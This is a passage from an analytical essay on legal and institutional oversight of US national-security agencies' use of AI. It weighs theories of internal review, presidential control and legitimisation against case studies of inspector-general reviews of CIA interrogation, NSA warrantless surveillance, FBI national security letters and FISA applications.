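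The proposal would also leave out some of the most dangerous uses. The uses O'Keefe suggests for the list are all domestic, so ranking targets in Iran would need no approval unless Congress added foreign wars. Congress could authorise routine updates in advance, but replacing the model would probably need another vote, which would be hard to fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target. Enforcement would depend partly on the Justice Department, which answers to the president. It would also depend on someone noticing that an agency had used a system Congress never approved. The people best placed to notice are the agency's own compliance staff and inspector general.

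## The case that internal oversight mostly legitimises what leaders have chosen

Katyal and Metzger disagree about what internal oversight needs, but both think it can restrain leaders. Other legal scholars suspect that its main effect is to make leaders' choices look acceptable. Margo Schlanger, a former civil liberties officer at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks reviewers ask too narrow a question. Michael Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, thinks reviewers belong to the same circle as the officials they review. Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think presidents accept limits to win trust and, with it, more power. These three claims are independent of one another.

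None of the four discussed AI in these works, but one example is enough to test all the arguments. Suppose a security agency wants to run a frontier model on location data it has bought, to identify people who may be planning violence.

### Lawful, but is it wise?

In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, Schlanger (2014) described the approach of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, as "intelligence legalism". She defined this as the combination of rules with the status of law instead of mere policy, some limited enforcement by courts, and more power for lawyers (quoted in *Beyond Intelligence Legalism*, 2015). In the article's abstract, she called even perfect compliance "too paltry a goal" (reproduced in *The NSA and "Intelligence Legalism"*).

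Schlanger set out her reasons in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*. Hundreds of people in and around the intelligence agencies work mainly on compliance and oversight, but they ask whether an agency can lawfully do something and rarely whether it should. This would matter less if the law already balanced security against liberty, but she argued that it doesn't try to. Judges interpreting the Constitution set a minimum, and they hesitate to recognise a new right because that rules out partial solutions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the NSA to limit its intrusion on Americans' privacy only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows, so any such need can outweigh privacy. Executive Order 12333, a general charter for intelligence work, does aim for a balance, but by 2014 no president had added any substantive new protection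 for liberty to it, despite decades of change in surveillance technology.

Schlanger thought that intelligence lawyers serve their client and the rule of law, which is different from defending civil liberties, and that officials often treat a lawyer's approval as reason enough to go ahead. Compliance also takes up most of the available attention. She counted more than a dozen offices that did compliance or civil liberties work. Two of them, the privacy board and the NSA's own civil liberties office, had a role in policy, and they were the newest and smallest.

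Review can make a programme harder to change. Defenders of surveillance cite court supervision as evidence that the surveillance is appropriate as well as lawful. When the privacy board declined to call one large surveillance programme illegal, its report had little influence.

If Schlanger is right, AI review will tend to become a checklist. In the example, lawyers would confirm that the agency had bought the data legally, that its analysts had completed their training, and that it would delete results on schedule. They might add a logging requirement. But nobody would be responsible for asking whether finding a few suspects justifies scoring millions of people, and officials could tell Congress that the system had passed review. This prediction would be wrong if reviewers often narrowed or rejected lawful uses because they were unwise.

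Checking for legality does exclude many abuses, however. In Democracy's *Infiltrate the NSA*, Schlanger describes how the NSA for decades collected most of the international telegrams sent from the United States. After 1978, a compliance officer who asked only whether this was lawful would have had good grounds to refuse it. Schlanger accepts that law achieves something, since a court with no real effect could not make surveillance look acceptable. But she argues that these gains make political reform harder to win.

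An episode from 2004 supports both sides. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance, reportedly the bulk collection of internet data, was illegal, and President Bush withdrew his approval. *National Security and Double Government* (Glennon, 2014) reports that government lawyers immediately began looking for another legal basis. Four months later, a surveillance court judge issued an order that, the NSA's inspector general wrote, "essentially gave NSA the same authority". The lawyers had stopped the collection, and when it resumed a court supervised it for the first time. But they had ruled only on whether the collection was lawful, and the NSA went on to collect much the same data as before.

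Another writer for Just Security doubts that the NSA followed the rules at all, and suspects that it used legalism as cover for whatever it wanted to do. Jotwell's review of Schlanger's article accepts her picture of an agency committed to compliance. The right remedy depends on which view is correct. If officials sincerely follow the rules, better rules would help, as would Schlanger's proposal to give more power to insiders who care about civil liberties. If officials use the law as cover, new rules would only give them more of it, and someone would have to check what the agency actually does with its models and data.

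### Reviewers from the same network

Glennon argued that a network of several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement officials makes national security policy, while presidents, Congress and the courts mostly go along with it. He called these officials Trumanites, after the president who set up the modern security agencies. A new president can replace very few of the people below them. In 2004 only 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees at the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees.

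Glennon's main evidence is that President Obama kept most of Bush's security policies. Goldsmith had credited this continuity largely to outside pressure, while Glennon argues that it happened because the same network stayed in place. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, noticed that Goldsmith had also suggested something close to Glennon's explanation, and left the question of which cause mattered more to future research.

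Members of the network can act alike without conspiring because they face similar incentives. If they protect the country too much, most of the burden falls on taxpayers and the people under surveillance. If they protect it too little and an attack succeeds, they get the blame. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate threats, and programmes are easier to expand than to cut. Officials also lose influence if they seem soft. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith recalled that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave him a friendly warning about always advising against the use of force.

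Glennon expected the new judges or rival agencies that Katyal proposed inside the network to fail for the same reasons as Congress and the courts, and thought they might become another layer that hides who really decides. He pointed to the FBI's reviews of shootings by its own agents, who killed or wounded about 150 people between 1993 and early 2011. The FBI's inspectors found every shooting justified. That record is suspicious, though it does not show how many of the shootings were unjustified. After Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA surveillance in 2013, Obama announced an independent panel to review it. Glennon noted that the panel operated under the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA.

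Another of his examples fits his theory less well, because it is better evidence of a president's power over internal reviewers than of the network's. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office had to abandon an inquiry into how department lawyers had approved warrantless surveillance, because its investigators could not get security clearances. The attorney general testified that Bush had personally intervened to stop the inquiry.

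Glennon's argument implies that AI programmes will survive reviews and changes of president largely intact. A reviewer who blocks the location model may face an inquiry if someone it would have flagged later kills people, but if the reviewer approves it, the people it wrongly flags will probably never find out. An experienced official will see that wrongly approving the model is safer for the reviewer than wrongly blocking it.

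The University of Virginia's *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls his theory "only partly correct", because the White House had led recent changes in policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Glennon could reply that the network he describes includes the National Security Council's professional staff, about 175 people who work for the president, so a policy led from the White House may still come from the network. But this makes the theory hard to disprove. Since January 2025, President Trump has also removed many inspectors general and reversed his predecessor's AI policy, which counts against Glennon's claim that presidential control is nominal. Even if Glennon is wrong about who is in charge, he could still be right about incentives. Reviewers would still fear being blamed for an attack, and they now have more reason to fear the president too.

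### Limits that buy trust

*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) explains why a president would accept a limit that nobody can force on him. It argues that Congress and the courts know too little to monitor the executive well, especially on national security. Voters and legislators therefore struggle to tell a president who would use new powers for the public good from one who would abuse them, because both would say the same things. They may then refuse powers that they would happily give to a president they trusted.

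A well-meaning president can show good faith by taking a step that would hurt an ill-meaning one much more. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans in charge of the War and Navy Departments, where they could have exposed him if his war strategy had strayed too far from the public interest. Posner and Vermeule suggested that Bush could have promised not to invade Iraq in 2003 unless an independent commission found substantial evidence of weapons of mass destruction. He would have kept the legal power to invade, but breaking the promise would have damaged him politically. The public could then have inferred that the weapons were his real reason for war.

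Such promises can take legal form. An executive order binds the president while it is in force, and courts may enforce it, but he can repeal it if he can bear the damage to his reputation. Posner and Vermeule compare him to a dessert addict who tells his friends he is on a diet so that breaking it will be embarrassing.

They recommend this to presidents as a useful device, not as a criticism of oversight. Sceptics still have reason to ask why leaders accept a review, since the limit is meant to persuade Congress and the public to grant more discretion. They also thought Katyal's plan was self-defeating, because a president as power-hungry as he assumed would not adopt internal checks, and the inactive Congress he described would not impose them.

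If their argument is right, leaders will limit their own use of AI when they need something from people who distrust them, such as money from Congress, intelligence from allies or models from a supplier. The limits will last as long as the need does. A new president loses little by dropping them, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, because he has staked none of his own reputation on them.

Outsiders can also use this argument to judge a promise about AI. A leader who intends to misuse AI risks almost nothing by signing a statement of responsible-AI principles, so outsiders learn very little from the signature. That leader would risk much more by publishing the location model's error rate every month and promising to suspend the model if the rate rises above a certain figure.

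Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, went further. According to Huq, it argued that law, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the executive even in ordinary times, and that the main constraint is public opinion. Glennon shared their low opinion of legal checks but rejected their faith in politics, arguing that if politics restrained the executive well, it would have produced stronger laws.

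Huq objects that law and politics work together. When Obama tried to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, Congress stopped him by attaching conditions to spending bills. During the 2008 financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. He would have had little reason to do this if the law did not bind him.

Posner and Vermeule argue that in 2008 Congress pushed back a little, but events and the executive's proposals drove the outcome. This is a fair description of the bank bailout, but it does not explain Guantánamo, where Congress defeated a policy the president wanted. Metzger had already made a similar argument about inspectors general and congressional committees.

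### When the review goes badly

A favourable review helps a leader only if people believe it could have been unfavourable. Posner and Vermeule similarly argue that a president's promise to let a commission judge his decision afterwards binds him only if he would suffer from its criticism. A leader who uses reviewers to win trust therefore takes a risk, which gives the reviewers some power. Once an agency has told Congress that its civil liberties office approved the location model, it will find it hard to dismiss a later finding by the same office that the model is unreliable.

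Leaders can reduce the risk by asking reviewers only whether a programme is lawful, or by classifying the report, as the Pentagon did with its inspector general's evaluation of Maven. They can also choose reviewers who don't want to know too much. In 1975 President Ford set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to investigate the CIA's domestic activities. William Colby, who ran the CIA, recalled Rockefeller asking him in private, "do you really have to present all this material to us?" The commission's report did not cover the CIA's attempts to assassinate Fidel Castro. A Senate committee then investigated the plots and published its own report.

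## The case that the president should control the overseers

Katyal, Metzger and Schlanger all want some officials inside the government to be able to stand up to a president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory object to that independence. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, so in their view anyone who uses that power must follow the president's direction and leave if the president says so. Voters, who can remove a president, have no control over an official whom nobody can dismiss.

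Chief Justice John Roberts gave the most recent full statement of the argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. He relied heavily on the history of the 1780s, when most American states made their governors act with a council. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted the same for the country because they feared a new king. Alexander Hamilton replied that people who share executive power can hide their faults behind one another, so the public cannot tell whom to punish. Charles Pinckney, another delegate, warned that an able council would thwart the president, while with a weak one "he will shelter himself under their sanction". Pinckney's weak council closely resembles the kind of review that Schlanger and other sceptics describe, one that makes a leader's choice look acceptable.

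In 1789 James Madison told Congress that officials should form a "chain of dependence". The lowest officers would depend on those above them, the highest on the president, and the president on the community.

A protected AI reviewer would break this chain. If the reviewer blocked a model that would have detected a missile attack, voters might punish the president for the deaths even though he wanted to use the model, and they would have no way to punish the reviewer. The president could also blame the reviewer for approving a bad model.

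Roberts also doubted that protected officials are neutral. He thought officials whom the president doesn't control usually end up serving Congress. Metzger sees those ties to Congress as the source of an overseer's influence, but to a supporter of the unitary theory, they let a few committee members, whom most of the country never voted for, run part of the executive.

The theory does not require a president to be able to fire everyone. In *The Most Dangerous Branch*, Cass Sunstein, a law professor who has worked in the Justice Department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, told Goldsmith that the theory's supporters should accept civil service protections, because junior staff still follow the president's policy through their superiors. Career staff who test models could therefore keep their job protection, but the theory would not allow Katyal's Director of Adjudication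 to be protected from dismissal without cause.

The case for presidential control is less clear for inspectors general and the privacy board. Roberts left open the status of offices that only investigate and inform. That fairly describes an audit office, but many inspectors general also investigate crimes. *A President Unbound*, a critique in the California Law Review, notes that in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court allowed Congress to protect an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that investigating and prosecuting crimes are executive powers.

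The history is also less settled than Roberts made it sound. Sunstein thinks the early Congress probably believed it could limit the president's power to dismiss senior officials but chose not to. He called the question "really hard". But the argument from accountability does not have to depend on the history, and Elena Kagan had already made a version of it that leaves Congress in charge.

### Kagan's milder version

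Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, published *Presidential Administration* (2001) while a visiting professor at Harvard, soon after working on domestic policy in President Clinton's White House. She accepted that Congress may shield officials from the president. She argued that when a statute gives a decision to a cabinet secretary and does not mention the president, he may normally tell the secretary what to decide, unless Congress has ruled this out. She did not think he could do the same to an independent commission. Roberts quoted the article in *Slaughter*, but Kagan joined the dissent.

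Kagan cared a good deal about how openly presidents use their power over agencies. President Reagan had the White House budget office review major regulations and usually tried to conceal his staff's influence. Clinton sent agencies public directives and announced the results as his own policy. Kagan preferred Clinton's method because people could see who was responsible.

She also thought that a president has more reason than other officials to care what the whole country wants, even in a second term, because he is then thinking about his successor and his place in history. She put little weight on election mandates, since a vote for a candidate is rarely a vote for each of his policies. She argued instead that without the president, decisions would fall to civil servants, interest groups and congressional committees, whose links to the general public are weaker.

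Kagan also argued that presidential control gives government what Hamilton called "energy". Large organisations tend to keep doing what they have always done, and a divided Congress often cannot make them change. Reagan pushed agencies to regulate less and Clinton pushed them to regulate more, and each got policies that Congress would not have passed. Kagan thought this favoured presidential control if a government's capacity to act matters more than never making an error.

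Kagan set limits on presidential control, and they carry over to AI quite well. A president should not override purely scientific findings, though he may decide how much risk to accept. Testers would establish how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks, and the president or his appointees would decide whether that rate is tolerable. Kagan would also have barred presidents from directing prosecutions, because personal favours and vendettas are most dangerous there. Under that limit, a president could tell the Justice Department to use AI to find fraud, but he could not tell it which of the people the system flags to charge.

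Kagan's critics thought these limits too weak. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, argued that Kagan's way of reading statutes let her bypass the constitutional objections to a president usurping power. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) argued that agencies' professional staff should remain able to resist the White House, but acknowledged that most scholars probably disagreed.

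Kagan was also writing about domestic regulation, which agencies publish and courts often review. Her argument is much harder to make for secret military and intelligence programmes.

### Commanders, reviewers and suppliers

The Trump administration makes the accountability argument about military AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for what happens at every level below them. A reviewer with a veto would share the commander's power but not the responsibility.

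Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also argues for speed. In the AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called military AI a race and ordered that each of seven flagship projects have a single accountable leader. In a speech that month, he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the department would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

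People can die because of delays, and a reviewer who only has to avoid approving a faulty system has little reason to hurry. But Glennon would expect reviewers to approve too much. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office also seems unlikely to have delayed much, since it is understaffed and has no veto.

Officials used a similar argument against Anthropic. Small Wars Journal reported that Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the company refused. The Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in those uses but said no company would dictate terms to the military, according to the German broadcaster DW. The blog post *Anthropic and the DoW* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, as saying that technology deeply embedded in the military must be under the exclusive control of elected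 and appointed leaders. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that radar, jet engines and GPS came from private industry, which got no veto over their use.

This argument is strong against a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation, but weaker against one that states its terms before it sells, because the Pentagon can refuse those terms and buy elsewhere. *Anthropic and the DoW* accepts that ending the contract would have been legitimate, but objects to the threats that went further, such as the threat to declare the company a supply chain risk.

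Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) proposes that Congress prohibit any military uses of AI the public finds unacceptable, so that nobody has to depend on the goodwill of a department or a company. A supporter of the unitary theory can agree, because the theory concerns who carries out the law and leaves Congress free to write it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined Roberts, also wanted the Court to restore legislative power to Congress, according to Smith's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a commentary by a Heritage Foundation lawyer.

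This is probably the best answer to the objection that the theory leaves presidents unchecked. But a president who controls the reviewers can also veto new limits, as Katyal warned, and may then face little resistance before the next election.

### Audits that report to the president

Someone can oppose independent overseers and still support oversight. Presidents cannot watch every agency, and the public blames them when agencies fail, so they have good reason to want honest audits. A president would want to know if a targeting model kept failing, or if a general was concealing the failures. Reagan's review of regulations was a demanding internal check on agencies, and the officials who ran it answered to him.

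The administration's AI policy includes checks of this kind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "rigorous oversight" and sends some reports to the president's own advisers. Under Hegseth's strategy, project leaders demonstrate their progress to the deputy secretary every month, and anyone who refuses to give data to the chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

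Such checks are well suited to catching subordinates who ignore their leaders, but they cover only what the leaders ask about. Hegseth's public memo calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission but does not mention error rates or harm to civilians. An auditor the president can fire also has a reason to soften bad news about a project the president likes. Some leaders would rather not hear bad news at all, as Rockefeller's private question to the CIA's director suggests.

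### What voters cannot see

The accountability argument assumes that voters know what the president has done. Hamilton praised a single executive both for its "secrecy" and for making misconduct easy to discover. But a president can use a classified AI programme without the public discovering any misconduct.

Kagan acknowledged that hidden control gives presidents more freedom to favour narrow interests, but she thought the presidency attracts so much attention that almost nothing it does stays hidden for long. Reagan's regulatory review did become a public controversy despite his efforts to keep it hidden. But companies and campaigners follow regulations closely, whereas the public cannot see a classified list of targets. After the surveillance court approved the NSA's bulk collection of internet data, Americans voted in three presidential elections before Snowden's leaks revealed it.

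Another reply follows from Kagan's comparative reasoning. Voters cannot see what a protected reviewer does in secret either, and at least they chose the president. This is a good reason not to give a secret reviewer a veto, but a poor one for letting the president control what the reviewer tells Congress, since voters' representatives can hold him to account only if they hear about the programme. Someone who accepts the accountability argument could therefore support overseers who cannot block anything but whom the president cannot silence. Roberts's exception for offices that only investigate and inform might allow such overseers.

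### Unlawful orders

The unitary theory does not let presidents break the law. The Constitution requires them to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority exercised for a "lawful objective". Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, but when a use is secret, government lawyers will be the first and often the only people to decide whether it is lawful.

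Kagan thought presidents were more likely than agencies to stretch a statute. Courts had struck down Clinton's regulation of tobacco and his order against contractors who permanently replaced striking workers. She did not expect Congress to stop such overreach, because the president could veto its bills, so she relied on judges instead. Yet Goldsmith told Sunstein that very few of the matters he handled at the Office of Legal Counsel ever reached a court, because they were secret or nobody had the right to sue. In such cases, he said, the law depends on the integrity of the executive's own lawyers.

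Sunstein described a dispute in which the Department of Homeland Security thought another department's plan was illegal. The other department answered that nobody would have standing to sue. Homeland Security officials replied that they had sworn an oath to follow the law, and they won the argument. A supporter of presidential control can fairly point out that stopping the plan did not require an independent office. But the plan was stopped because the people deciding agreed that the law mattered, and Sunstein acknowledged that this does not always happen.

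Roberts's reasoning suggests that a president is responsible for the officials he keeps and, after he fires someone, for those who remain. Voters can therefore also judge him for firing a lawyer who objects to an illegal use of AI. But they can do that only if they learn why the lawyer left, and a lawyer who worked on a classified programme may not be free to tell them.

### Where the four views agree

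None of the four views would let an unelected reviewer overrule a president on policy. Katyal let presidents override every check he proposed, and Metzger looked to Congress and the courts to give internal findings force. Glennon objected that unelected officials already decide too much.

All four also require that someone outside the executive can see who decided what. Kagan wanted presidents to give their orders in public, and Katyal wanted Congress to hear of every override. The promises Posner and Vermeule describe bind a president only if other people can tell when he has broken them. A president who keeps both an AI programme and its review secret from Congress would meet none of these conditions, even if every official involved had followed his orders.

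## What inspectors general changed in intelligence agencies

The years after the attacks of 2001 are a good test of these views, because inspectors general (IGs) investigated several secret practices that leaders valued, and the public can now read much of what they found. In Executive Functions, Goldsmith cites the reviews of CIA interrogation and of the FBI's national security letters as examples of IGs holding the executive to account. Such famous cases probably make IGs look more effective than they are, because inquiries that an agency quietly stalled attract less attention. For each case, the questions are how the IG learned of the practice, who could read the findings, what changed, who forced the change and how long it took.

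### The CIA's interrogations

In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a secret review of how the agency had detained and interrogated suspected terrorists since September 2001. The CIA's head of operations had asked for an investigation after hearing of unauthorised methods. The *Special Review* (CIA Office of the Inspector General, 2004) describes mock executions, the use of a handgun and a power drill, and the death of a detainee after four days of brutal interrogation. It also concludes that nobody could easily measure whether particular techniques had produced information the CIA would not have got otherwise.

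CIA interrogators went beyond the coercive methods as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had approved them. *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar 2012) reports that they waterboarded one prisoner 183 times, although the agency had given assurances that any repetition would not be substantial. The review lists abuses but does not estimate how often interrogators broke the rules.

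Sinnar reports that the findings helped persuade the Office of Legal Counsel, which Goldsmith then ran, to withdraw its legal support. This is unusually good evidence for Katyal's argument, because the report had an effect within months even though the public didn't know about it. But under new leadership, the office approved harsh methods again at the CIA's request, and they remained available until President Obama banned them in January 2009.

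A letter from the CIA (2004) to Brent Scowcroft, who chaired the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, shows that the board had reviewed the inspector general's May 2004 report by that November, so the White House could not claim to be unaware of it. The public got only a redacted version, in August 2009, through a freedom-of-information request (ACLU, *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, 2009). Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, said reading the report helped convince him to reopen criminal investigations.

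In 2007, the CIA opened an investigation of its inspector general's office while he was still looking into the treatment of detainees. The office then had to accept a "quality control" officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints against it. This was much milder than the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025, but it gave the next CIA inspector general reason to expect similar treatment.

### The President's Surveillance Program

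Soon after the 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the participating agencies to review it. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) came out nearly eight years after the programme began.

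The IGs of the Justice Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). Four of the most important witnesses refused to talk: the former attorney general John Ashcroft, the former CIA director George Tenet, John Yoo and Vice President Cheney's aide David Addington. Sinnar later proposed that Congress let IGs subpoena former officials to testify about their time in government. Without that power, an official can avoid an IG's questions by resigning.

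Inspectors general concluded that President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to the Times account quoted by Nancy Pelosi's office in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). These findings came too late to change the programme. Government lawyers had stopped part of it in 2004, and a court had then let much of that collection resume. The 2008 statute that ordered the review also created a new legal basis for warrantless collection aimed at foreigners abroad.

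The order from Congress still mattered. Bush had blocked the Justice Department's ethics office in 2006, but the IGs were able to write a public report and a classified one. Parts of the classified report became public only after the Times sued, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*.

### National security letters

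With a national security letter, the FBI can demand a person's phone, internet, bank or credit records without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign these letters and required only that the records be relevant to a national security investigation. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

When Congress renewed the act, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to look for improper use of national security letters. His staff interviewed more than 100 FBI employees, visited four field offices and read 77 case files containing 293 letters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) describes 22 possible violations, in 17 of the files (22 per cent), that the FBI had never reported. The entire FBI had reported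 only 26 over the three years reviewed. In 60 per cent of the files, agents had also broken the FBI's own rules on paperwork, for example by leaving out a supervisor's approval.

The IG estimated that the FBI's central database was missing about 6 per cent of requests, so the department had been giving Congress figures that were too low.

The worst practice was the FBI's use of "exigent letters". Between March 2003 and December 2005, a headquarters unit sent at least 739 of them to three phone companies and obtained records on about 3,000 numbers. The letters cited an emergency, though often there was none, and stated that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. Fine's staff checked 25 of the letters and could not confirm that the FBI had requested a subpoena beforehand for any of them.

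FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004, and one of them thought the letters were illegal. For nearly two years the lawyers urged the unit to use the letters only in real emergencies. They offered staff to speed up proper requests, but the unit never accepted. The lawyers also suggested opening broad "umbrella" investigations so that each request could be attached to a case. Katyal would recognise these lawyers as insiders who had the facts early and objected, but Schlanger would notice that much of their advice was about making the paperwork lawful.

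Sinnar reports that the unit used the letters far less once it knew the IG was investigating, and that the FBI banned them after his report. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing the same month, published as *Inspector General's Independent Report on the FBI's Use of National Security Letters*. The FBI built a new system for tracking letters, trained its agents and set up an Office of Integrity and Compliance.

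The FBI also checked Fine's work with a much larger random sample, a tenth of the relevant case files from 2003 to 2006. Fine (2008) told Congress in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* that the FBI had found possible violations in 9.43 per cent of national security letters, against 7.5 per cent in his own sample. That implied as many as 6,400 violations over four years. FBI staff had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the possible violations that the FBI's inspectors found. Fine's staff reviewed the same files and found violations that those inspectors had missed.

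The FBI kept its power to issue national security letters. On the day the 2007 report came out, the FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called the letters an "indispensable investigative tool". After banning exigent letters, the FBI claimed a different legal basis for asking phone companies to hand over records voluntarily. The IG asked Congress to control the use of this authority, but by 2012 Congress had not acted. According to the magazine Reason, a later IG follow-up found that the FBI had significantly improved its handling of national security letters but that some problems remained.

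### Applications to the surveillance court

The FBI needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The court hears only the government's side, so it depends on the FBI to get the facts right. After the court complained in 2000 about errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures, which require agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application.

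Fine's successor, Michael Horowitz, examined four applications from 2016 and 2017 to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. *DOJ OIG Releases Review of Four FISA Applications* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports that his staff read more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. Horowitz told Congress in *Fixing FISA* (2023) that they found 17 significant errors and omissions, which resulted mainly from FBI investigators not giving Justice Department lawyers all the relevant information. The department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had lacked the evidence the law requires.

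Horowitz then had to find out whether the Page case was an isolated one. Auditors went to eight field offices and selected 29 of the 3,399 applications that the FBI had made to surveil Americans in the five fiscal years to 2019. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of its Woods Procedures* (Horowitz, 2020), a memorandum to the FBI's director, reported that the FBI could not find the original files for four applications and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements.

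The FBI and the Justice Department rechecked the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. They considered four of these material and thought none had undermined the case for surveillance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes one of the four, in which an application stated that the target supported an organisation but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. The auditors also found 209 statements with no support in the file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere.

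The Page applications seem to have been much worse than usual, though the department was judging its own errors. Field staff at first denied 30 errors that the department's lawyers later reported to the court, and they dismissed one of the four material errors as "subjective".

The court forced the government to make many of the corrections. Eight days after the Page report, it ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications accurate. It then appointed an outside adviser, who found the FBI's plan insufficient, and the government added more measures. Four days after the 2020 memorandum, the court ordered the government to assess the errors in all 29 applications. The FBI's director had also ordered more than 40 corrective actions, and Attorney General William Barr told the bureau to create an internal audit office. Margulies, in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*,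 credits the Page report, along with disclosures about FBI searches of data collected under section 702, with bringing the surveillance law's weaknesses to public attention.

This case provides little evidence about whether an IG can restrain a president. Trump was in office when the Page report appeared, and he had good reason to welcome criticism of the FBI, which had investigated his campaign. The surveillance of Page had also ended two years before the report.

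### When inspectors general protect rights

Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* compares five IG reviews from the years after 2001. They covered the CIA interrogations, the FBI letters, the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants, the transfer of the Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, and the military's monitoring of protests. The reviews varied widely in independence and rigour. Delays in getting information prolonged the Department of Homeland Security IG's investigation of Arar's case.

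The 2003 report on the detained immigrants partly answers Schlanger's complaint that reviewers ask only whether something is lawful. Although the Office of Legal Counsel had approved the detentions and the courts had not yet ruled on them, the Justice Department's IG criticised the harm to innocent people and faulted government lawyers for not questioning the policy harder. The report helped some former detainees win a settlement.

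Sinnar found that IGs protect rights best when they expose a practice that no court has seen, judge it by standards broader than enforceable law, or redesign an agency's internal procedures. They did much less to limit the agencies' powers. None of the five reviews ruled on constitutional questions, and even the stronger reviews led to no penalties for senior officials and no remedy for most victims. IGs depend on Congress and agency leaders to carry out reforms, and politicians have little to gain from defending immigrants, foreigners or other unpopular minorities.

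Sinnar's later article, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), compared the Justice Department's IG with two other kinds of overseer, including the civil liberties office at Homeland Security that Schlanger had led for two years. The office advised on policy from the inside, but former staff said that the border and immigration agencies ignored its recommendations. When Congress members and campaigners objected to border agents searching travellers' laptops without any suspicion, the office sided with the agents without independently testing their claim that security required the searches. Schlanger has defended that decision, and Sinnar had co-written a report criticising the searches.

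The office's biggest gain on national security came from outside pressure. In 2009 it objected to an intelligence bulletin about right-wing extremism, but the department issued it anyway. After Republicans in Congress reacted furiously, the office was told to review the department's intelligence reports for threats to free speech.

Sinnar concluded that independent reviewers who can speak to Congress and the public are better placed to change policy than advisers inside the agency. This supports Metzger more than Katyal, but it also exposes a weakness in Metzger's account. Inspectors general are most needed where secrecy is greatest, because nobody else can see the practice, but that secrecy also limits their ability to appeal to outsiders.

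Even a strong IG can become less effective. By 2015 the Justice Department's IG was taking longer to finish its reviews on individual rights, and it blamed the department for withholding information. Congress strengthened IGs' right to agency records in 2016.

### Why accepted recommendations can mislead

IGs often measure their success by how many recommendations agencies accept and complete, and the FBI did very well by that measure. It agreed to all 17 recommendations in Fine's 2008 report on the letters, and the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to all ten in the 2021 audit of surveillance applications. The auditors closed five of those ten immediately because the agencies had already changed their policies. By April 2023, according to Horowitz, the IG had closed 11 of the 12 recommendations from the 2020 memorandum and the 2021 audit combined.

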